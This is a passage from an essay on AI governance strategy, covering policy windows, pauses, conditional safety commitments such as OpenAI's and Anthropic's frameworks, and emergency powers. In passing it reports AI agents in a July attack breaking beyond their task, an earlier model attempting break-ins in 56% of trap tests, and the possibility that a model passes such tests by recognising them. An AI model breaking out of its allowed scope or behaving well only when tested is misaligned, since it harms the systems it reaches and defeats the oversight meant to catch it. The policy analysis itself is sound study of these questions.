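They consider it useful to answer the first question and essential to answer the other two. One of their examples is a provision in Obama's health reform that let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26, which immediately gave many families a reason to defend the law. Illinois's audit requirement could work in a similar way, because auditing firms will want to keep the business and may lobby other states to copy it.

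This strategy conflicts with the usual advice to keep small steps reversible. Mistakes in a policy that is hard to undo are hard to fix, and AI researchers have already changed their minds about basic matters such as what to include in training data. The conflict is smaller if governments make the means of correction, such as inspections and incident reports, hard to undo but keep specific tests and thresholds easy to change.

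The process may also be too slow. Levin and colleagues describe how a small provision connected with the Endangered Species Act of 1973 changed forestry in the Pacific Northwest, but not until the 1990s. They accept that a policy has to change behaviour before time runs out. Governments with two years left could use only the quickest of these mechanisms.

### Long stillness and sudden change

Legislation sometimes moves faster than average. A policy may barely change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists and interest groups used to the existing arrangements. A shock brings in other people, who may see the problem differently and have the votes to act.

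A policy window is the short period in which such a change is possible. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that a window opens when people recognise a problem, someone has a proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created NASA, the research agency now called DARPA, and a large education programme. Watney cites this example and the Patriot Act, which followed the September 11 attacks even more quickly. Watney expects one or more such moments for AI in the coming years.

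The summer of 2026 met two of Kingdon's conditions. The attack on Hugging Face made the problem visible, and proposals ranged from voluntary guidelines to a permanent ban. Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a bill to prohibit self-improving AI, and OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global standards. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that by late November, senators were calling for action and the country had a national policy for screening orders of synthetic DNA. But the president still opposed strict regulation, and no major federal AI law is known to have passed by early December. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

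Change came faster inside companies. OpenAI paused training twice, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. So the summer created an opportunity for proposals and voluntary measures, but it is too early to say whether it created one for legislation. If Congress moved as fast as it did after Sputnik, it would pass laws by July 2027. Further incidents could also keep attention on the subject longer than one shock would.

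How a legislature uses a window depends partly on how people explain the shock. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to calling the July agents "rogue" and blamed faulty incentives in a task OpenAI had given them, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. People who accept her explanation would probably start with stricter rules for tests, while those who think the agents had slipped out of human control are more likely to want a ban. Investigators may need months to establish which explanation is better, and the window could close before they finish.

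### What urgency does to large and small measures

A short deadline weakens the case for slow trial and error, but it also makes a sweeping bad decision more likely. Officials in a hurry consult fewer people, and Weick would expect frightened officials to fall back on familiar plans. Companies and agencies that have already written a proposal have an advantage, whether or not the proposal fits the problem. Watney warns that if nobody has prepared good options, lawmakers will choose among panic, symbolic gestures and rules that industry wrote.

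Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each full cycle of small corrections halves the remaining risk. A well-designed large measure would cut the risk to 2%. A badly designed one would leave it at 10% and do other harm equivalent to two more percentage points of risk. Suppose also that governments design half of large measures badly when they hurry, but only a fifth when they have time to prepare.

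| Policy | Expected loss, as a percentage of a full catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Small steps, with no time for a full cycle | 10% |
| Large measure, designed in a hurry | 7% |
| Small steps, with one full cycle | 5% |
| Large measure, designed carefully | 4% |
| Small steps, with two full cycles | 2.5% |

In this example, the hurried measure is better than small steps that never complete a cycle, but worse than small steps that complete one. Small steps that complete two cycles are better than even a careful large measure. Governments that are unsure how much time they have should therefore find out how long their correction cycle is, because halving it is as useful as doubling the time left.

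The result also depends on how much harm a botched measure does. If that harm were equivalent to more than eight percentage points instead of two, the hurried measure would be worse than completing no cycle. A poorly drafted pause is unlikely to do that much damage, but a permanent agency with unchecked powers might.

Large measures can be slow too. Anthropic points out in its June report that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A government that rejects small steps because it has only two years left can't assume it will get a verified treaty in that time.

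### Whether a pause restores the time to learn

Supporters of a pause can argue that this one sweeping measure would let people handle the risk incrementally. If a dangerous system is a year away and each correction takes a year, people have time for only one. A three-year pause would give them time for four. Amodei's milder plan to slow development by a year or two rests largely on the same reasoning.

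Christiano gives another reason to pause early. He argues that AI companies' security is too weak for them to slow down safely in the middle of an intelligence explosion. China might steal the model or the methods behind it, and the companies would then feel unable to stop even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano doubts today's risk assessments would detect such problems in time. Christiano wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their secrets, which on this view would keep a later pause possible.

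The argument for a pause is sound, but more time meets only one of the conditions that small steps need to work. Four attempts with the same unreliable tests may be little better than one, so researchers would have to use the pause to improve the tests or find another way to learn from systems that are still safe to study.

Governments might not use extra time well. They have had plenty of time to deal with climate change, and Levin and colleagues found that emissions were still accelerating after 20 years of effort. Each postponement made the next one seem acceptable. A pause in AI could also reduce the sense of urgency that made the pause possible. Patel's subtitle for the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo quotes a line from it: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

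Some of the time gained could also be lost when the pause ends. Goldstein reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, roughly quadrupling annually. If capacity kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause in training, companies would restart with about 16 times as much computing power. They could then move much faster than before, so the pause might delay dangerous AI by considerably less than two years. Limits on chip production would reduce this effect but make the pause a much larger intervention.

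OpenAI's 11-day pause avoided some of these problems because the company had said that before restarting it needed to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further. A pause of several years would need conditions that outsiders could check in the same way. MIRI's suggested conditions, such as a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, leave far more room for argument about when the work is finished.

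## Approaches that join small steps to readiness for large ones

A government that doesn't know how much time it has could take small steps now and prepare larger ones in case it needs them. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in how much they settle beforehand. Some would build up only information and staff, while others would specify both a drastic measure and the event that would trigger it.

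### Building capacity before using it

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later, which is a way of buying option value. Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did.
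2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with so much military importance.
4. Building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

An earlier draft by Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption, that the benefits would probably outweigh the risks. Without it, a pessimist can accept all the remaining assumptions. But Winter and Bullock still reject strict regulation, partly because new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That rule of thumb is little help with a technology that might be an exception.

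They recommend several measures:

- Companies would report sensitive safety information to the government in confidence and publish the rest. Auditors would later check whether each company's safety plan is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it.
- The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a rule. California's SB 53 protects only those whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.
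- Agencies would test models, hire more experts than they need at present, and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.
- Regulators, not legislatures, would define which models the rules cover.
- Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what federal policy should replace them.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows the risk of fixing a definition in a statute. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

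Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on companies. This is believable for reporting. They estimate that a rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. They admit that audits cost more. Acting on the information can cost more still. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them.

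The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that a measure is justified if it has a 5% chance of improving how such powerful AI arrives, even if the money is otherwise wasted. This resembles the argument from extreme stakes to extreme measures, though taxpayers can recover from a wasted budget. The test is also so easy to pass that it gives a government little help in choosing between two measures that both pass.

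Watney has more specific institutions in mind, and at least one is cheap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would need about $84 million a year to carry out all its duties under the Trump administration's AI plan. Watney would add a board to investigate AI accidents as impartially as an existing board investigates plane crashes, and a laboratory that spends heavily to find out how well the best models can perform dangerous tasks. Two or three organisations might pursue the same goal by different methods, so that the government could see which worked.

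He also wants experts to draft laws before a policy window opens, with the wording and practical details settled and supporters in both parties. He warns against confusing capable institutions with "staid and incrementalist" ones. If evidence of danger arrives quickly, capable institutions should be ready within a couple of years to support measures that would seem radical today.

A ready-made law can pass quickly whether or not it is good. Several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers were Justice Department requests that Congress had rejected in the 1990s. Drafts also go out of date, as advice on what to include in AI training data did within two or three years. Preparation is therefore safer when rival groups each write their own drafts and keep revising them.

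Neither plan settles when a government should stop preparing and act. Bullock (2026) concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate as a matter of national security. One reader replied that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

### Measures agreed in advance

Conditional commitments are meant to solve that problem. They combine a test for a dangerous capability, a threshold, and a measure to be taken if a model crosses that threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, summarized the idea as a rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that the idea appeals mainly because people can agree on the response without agreeing that the danger is near. Someone who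 thinks AI will never help to build a bioweapon can accept the commitment because they expect never to have to act on it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to set such thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model at all. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them never published the promised safety policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

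OpenAI had to apply the top threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

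The commitment evidently had some effect, since it helped delay a valuable product by several weeks. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided within 25 days that they were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

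Some of OpenAI's evidence was encouraging. OpenAI modelled traps on the July attack, giving a model the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56% of the tests when it ran without safeguards, and Astra never did. However, a model that recognised the traps would also have passed every test.

Conditional commitments can fail when test results are unclear. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. In May 2025 Anthropic sensibly adopted stricter safeguards without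 waiting for proof.

A threshold can also be too high. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated critical, was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The models that did the damage were therefore all below critical, the level at which the framework calls for a halt.

The trigger must also leave time to prepare the response. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, as task length does by Anthropic's estimate. If the safeguards take eight months to build, work on them must start when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. If they take one month, work can start at about 84% of that level. An earlier trigger will cause more false alarms, and each one gives a company a reason to ask for a later trigger.

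Competition threatens these commitments more than poor tests do. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It dropped this in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new version turns some of the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also removes a threshold for models that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold for automated research applies to models that could compress two years of progress into one.

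Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They also valued the public risk reports that Anthropic must now issue every three to six months. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single increase makes anyone stop. Both views are reasonable, because the new policy gives outsiders more information but they can no longer count on it to produce a halt. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

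So far, companies have kept these commitments when that required extra safeguards or a few weeks' delay, but have weakened them when keeping them might have meant falling behind competitors. A law that bound every company in a country would remove much of this competitive pressure, though not the pressure from companies abroad. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also make such policies compulsory, which would help if Chinese and American regulators chose similar thresholds.

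### Broad reviews and agreements without shared reasons

Conditional commitments work only for dangers that someone has thought of. Mixed scanning, which Amitai Etzioni proposed in 1967, is a way to look for others. He compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that examines places where the first finds something odd. A government using it would make most decisions in small steps but regularly ask whether its general direction was still right. Etzioni thought small decisions usually follow from a few fundamental ones. American military spending, for example, jumped when the Korean War began, and the yearly adjustments afterwards started from that higher level.

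For AI, inspectors could deal with individual faults while a separate body reviewed the whole approach, including whether to halt some kinds of development. But such reviews easily become a formality, and Etzioni gave no exact rule for how often to hold them. A yearly review might be too rare, because an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. It would make more sense to review after each large gain in ability than on a fixed schedule.

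A government that wants to act on a review also needs allies, who may disagree about why AI is dangerous. They can still reach what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. Lindblom's liberals and conservatives reached one when they extended old-age insurance. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements between people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers, and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent. For example, both groups could support limits on systems that let governments secretly shape what citizens see and believe. The first group would want to protect privacy and political freedom now, and the second would want to stop one generation from making its values permanent.

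Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements can fail. The parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which changes nothing. They may end a useful argument too early. And the agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has established its limits.

That last problem is serious for AI. Amodei and the supporters of a ban might both vote for independent inspections, but Amodei would probably treat a good result as a reason to proceed carefully, while a supporter of the ban might not trust it. They would disagree less about a bad result. A coalition for inspections should therefore try to agree in advance on which results would stop a project, even if it can't agree on which would let one go ahead.

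### Delay, misuse and limits on power

People who want a ban can object that building capacity without making a decision is another form of delay. MIRI thinks a halt has to come before companies train a dangerous model, and companies will keep training models while agencies hire staff. The objection is strong if little time is left. Winter and Bullock themselves say the institutions take years to build, so a government with two years left might not have its experts in place until it was too late to use them. Bullock answers that even people who want strict rules should prefer this strategy to the present situation. That is right unless politicians treat the new agency as a substitute for the decision, as people in the carbon tax experiments treated a painless alternative as a substitute for the tax.

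Libertarians have the opposite worry, that officials will use a power because they have it. Bullock compares this to giving the government a hammer and hoping it doesn't start to imagine nails. He and Winter would rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a contract dispute in which the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They add that a government might want some of the same powers in a real emergency.

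This caution leaves a gap in their strategy, because their agencies would be well informed but might have to wait for a new law before they could stop a dangerous training run.

China already has more of this machinery. Its national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned firms and government offices because they already had the authority to do so. But ready-made powers also carry a danger. Chinese AI rules have mostly concerned what systems may output, and the government's main aim appears to be controlling information.

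A narrow scope, review by an outside body and a sunset clause can make a large power safer. Under a sunset clause, a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Such clauses restrained American surveillance only slowly after 2001. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and a parliamentary vote every six months, and most of its temporary powers had ended by late March 2022. But members of Parliament could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a package, which made the votes a weak check on any one of them.

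Expiry dates can also end a law that many people still want. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. Suppose a 20-year halt to advanced AI needed renewal every two years, and each vote had a 90% chance of success. The halt would have to survive nine votes, so its chance of lasting the full 20 years would be about 39%. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to emergency orders than to the decades-long halt MIRI has in mind.

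An emergency power to stop a training run could combine all three limits. It might cover only the few sites with enough chips to train the strongest models, require a court's approval within a week, and expire after 90 days unless the legislature extended it. Officials could still misuse it against a company they disliked, but they would have to persuade judges and then start again three months later.

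### Four cases

The best combination of small steps and readiness for large ones depends on whether people can undo the harm, how much time they have, and how clearly they can see the results of their actions.

| Case | Can people undo the harm? | Time available | Quality of feedback | Approach that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Partly, for each victim | Enough to correct the rules several times | Good | Ordinary laws, revised as abuses change |
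| Release of a dangerous model's weights | Hardly ever | Until the moment of release | Fair before release, useless for recall afterwards | A conditional commitment, enforced by law |
| A training run in which AI builds its successor | Perhaps not | Weeks or months | Poor | A power to halt, agreed in advance |
| Slow loss of human influence over institutions | At first, but less each year | Years or decades | Slow and scattered | Mixed scanning, with fixed limits |

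Sexual deepfakes of real people can do lasting damage to victims, but governments can still improve their rules to protect others. Victims can complain, and investigators can usually tell that an image is fake. Small steps therefore work well here, and they can include a complete ban on one kind of product, such as Europe's ban on nudification apps. An American law now requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. If that proves too slow, Congress can shorten the deadline. People who care about privacy, women's safety or public trust can all support these laws, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

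Learning from mistakes is a poor way to govern the release of model weights, because a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The decision has to come before release, which suits a conditional commitment. A company would test the model and withhold the weights if the model crossed a threshold. It could still offer the model through its own servers, as OpenAI did with Astra, and cut off access if people misused it. The law would have to apply to every company in the country, since otherwise the least careful one could release a dangerous model even if the others held back.

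The length of the restriction should depend on how long the danger lasts. A limit on a model that is good at hacking could lapse after some months, while a limit on one that could help someone make a new virus would have to last much longer. Ambiguous test results would sometimes prevent the release of a harmless model, and researchers would lose the benefits of studying it. That loss matters, but the company can still publish the weights later.

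**AI that builds its successor** is the strongest of the four cases for a sweeping measure, because a mistake might be permanent and each new model could be harder to understand than the one that built it. One sign of the critical level in OpenAI's framework is that AI produces a new generation of models in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have built about three more generations before it confirmed the danger. An earlier sign in the framework, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, will be harder to measure.

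Companies can't be expected to choose the right moment to stop while a rival is at the same point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Those reviews would come too late if the danger arose during research. A government would need its own inspectors inside the company, a trigger well below the dangerous level, and the power to halt the run temporarily. The halt would achieve little if rivals abroad kept going, so governments would have to negotiate similar triggers beforehand, because nobody could conclude a treaty in the few weeks between generations of models.

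Mixed scanning suits a slow loss of human influence better than a single threshold does, because there may never be a single dangerous model or a day on which people lose control. A ministry might let AI draft its rules, then assess their effects, then decide individual cases, and each change might save money. Every few years, reviewers could check how many essential services people could still run without AI, how far the government depends on taxing human work, and how often officials overrule an AI system's advice.

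The reviews would need fixed limits, such as minimum numbers of trained staff, or officials would record the decline without acting on it. If several measures kept getting worse despite these limits, the government would have evidence for a larger change, perhaps to taxes or to the decisions that the law reserves for people. The reviewers would probably use AI to collect and interpret the figures, so at least some of them should practise doing the job without it.
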